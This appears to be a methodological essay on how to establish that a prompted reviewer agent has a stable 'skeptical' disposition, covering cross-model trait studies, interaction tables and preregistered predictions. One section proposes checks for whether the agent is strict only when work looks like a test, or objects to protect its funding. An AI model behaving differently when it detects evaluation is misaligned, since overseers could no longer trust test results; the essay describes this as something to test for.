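Whether these results hold up depends on the sample size. If all four groups are independent, the 20-point loss of discrimination has a standard error of about 9 points with 100 summaries in each group. With 20 in each, the standard error is about 20 points, so the loss could easily be due to chance.

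### Changed wordings and tasks: the best case for traits

A reviewer agent could object consistently because of one phrase in its prompt or one peculiarity of the test papers. Wording the role prompt in several ways rules out the first explanation, and changing the kind of work the agent reviews rules out the second.

The best evidence that behaviour can stay consistent across tasks is about models, and comes from a study that did not vary role labels. Zhao and colleagues collected 345,667 published records of agents at work and analysed 27,803 of them, covering 80 models, 50 harnesses and 12 kinds of task. They measured 318 features, such as how often an agent moved from evaluating a result to making a plan, or what share of its words were negations. They then subtracted the average effects of task and harness and applied three tests.

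In the first test, they split each model's records on a task into random halves and compared them, which excludes features that depend on a few odd runs. In the second, they checked whether differences between models carried over to other tasks, which excludes habits tied to one kind of work. In the third, the model's identity had to account for at least 10% of the remaining variance, which excludes features on which models barely differ. Of the 318 features, 179 passed the first test, 118 of those also passed the second, and 79 passed all three.

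The 79 features fall into six dimensions. On the "planful" dimension, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K3 stated what they would do next at almost every step, while GPT-5.1 was among the models that did so least. The dimensions had little relation to the models' self-reports. For example, the "energetic" dimension correlated with self-reported extraversion at only 0.07.

The 10% threshold can be enough, though it seems low, because averaging over many runs raises reliability. At that threshold, a single run reveals little about the model, but by the formula for averages, the mean of 30 runs has a reliability of 0.77. Epstein made this argument about people, and applied to agents it makes a strong case that models have measurable traits.

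This is weaker evidence that skepticism is a trait. Of the 79 features, 48 concern word use, which is little indication of whether an agent checks a table. Zhao and colleagues excluded multi-agent runs, so their results don't show whether the traits persist when agents interact. Subtracting a harness's average effect does not remove effects specific to one model. The last test also discards dispositions that every model shares, such as a tendency to praise.

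Traits can also change between versions. The Claude models from 4.0 to 4.5 were among the most energetic, with phrases such as "Great, I can see", while Claude Opus 4.8 was among the least energetic. A builder who upgrades the model therefore needs to collect the evidence again, even if the prompt stays the same. To show that the label "skeptical" creates a trait of its own, someone would have to run the same kind of tests on labelled agents and their unlabelled controls.

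### Changed goals, test cues, memory and peers

An agent may behave consistently only because its conditions stay the same. Suppose a reviewer agent's prompt says that its office will lose funding if it publishes an error. The agent might then raise objections to protect the funding, and a version of the prompt that rewards acceptance would show whether it does. Giving the agent the same work with and without signs of a test would show whether it is strict only when it is being tested.

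Running the reviewer with an empty memory, and then with notes that praise or criticise the author, shows whether its behaviour depends on the notes instead of its role. Running it with agents that approve, with agents that object, and with no other agents shows whether its behaviour depends on the other agents.

The effect of the role may depend on the other conditions, so testing one condition at a time is not enough. In a second invented example, each figure is the percentage of flawed summaries that a reviewer objects to.

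| Reviewer | Alone | Among confident peers | Change with peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptic | 80 | 35 | −45 |
| Neutral | 50 | 25 | −25 |
| Role's effect | +30 | +10 | |

The role's average effect is (30 + 10)/2 = 20 points, and the peers' average effect is a reduction of (45 + 25)/2 = 35 points. A builder most needs to know that the role's effect falls from 30 points when the agent is alone to 10 among peers, which the averages do not show. The effect also falls when measured in odds, so the drop is not just a result of the lower percentages. The label multiplies the odds of an objection by 4 when the agent is alone and by about 1.6 among peers.

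The skeptic's objection rate is 45 points lower among peers than alone, but the neutral reviewer's is also 25 points lower, so only 20 points of the skeptic's drop reflect a weaker effect of the role. The skeptic among peers also objects less often than the neutral reviewer alone. If the builder starts with a neutral reviewer among peers, having it review alone adds 25 points, while calling it a skeptic adds 10. Before acting on this, the builder needs the objection rates for both roles, alone and among peers, on sound work, because peers may also prevent mistaken objections.

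### Predicting new cases

All the evidence described so far can come from conditions that the tester chose after seeing the results. Someone who tries ten wordings and five types of error, then reports the combinations in which the label worked, may have picked out ones that worked by chance. The tester can rule out this kind of selection by writing down predictions about new cases before testing them. For the reviewer, a prediction might be that, working alone, it will object to between 70% and 90% of the next 100 flawed summaries and to fewer than 30% of the sound ones.

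The prediction should also be more accurate than one based on the unlabelled control. If it isn't, the agent may still have a disposition, but the role didn't create it. The new cases must be ones where the role could affect behaviour. If the task requires every reviewer to compare each figure with the table, labelled and unlabelled agents will probably behave alike.

### What each level of evidence permits one to say

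Each wording below assumes that the agent also passed the earlier tests. A failed test narrows the claim but need not end the inquiry. For example, if a reviewer gives way to its peers, the evidence may still support saying that it has a stable disposition "when it works alone".

| Evidence | Wording it permits |
|---|---|
| The label | "was prompted as a skeptic" |
| Self-description | "describes itself as skeptical when asked" |
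| One transcript | "objected to this summary" |
| Repeated runs | "objects to most of the flawed summaries in this set" |
| Repeated runs with an unlabelled control | "objects more often with the label than without it" |
| Changed wordings and tasks | "objects more often in these kinds of work, under several phrasings of the role" |
| Changed goals | "does so even when its other instructions favour acceptance" |
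| Changed test cues | "does so whether or not the work looks like a test" |
| Changed memory and peers | "does so with these kinds of notes and colleagues" |
| Prediction of new cases | "tends to object under these conditions" |

The usefulness of the last wording depends on how well it lists the conditions. If predictions had confirmed the rates for the reviewer in the second example, a full version would include the model version, the prompt, the harness, and the claim that this agent tends to object to about 80% of flawed summaries when it works alone and about 35% when confident colleagues have approved them.
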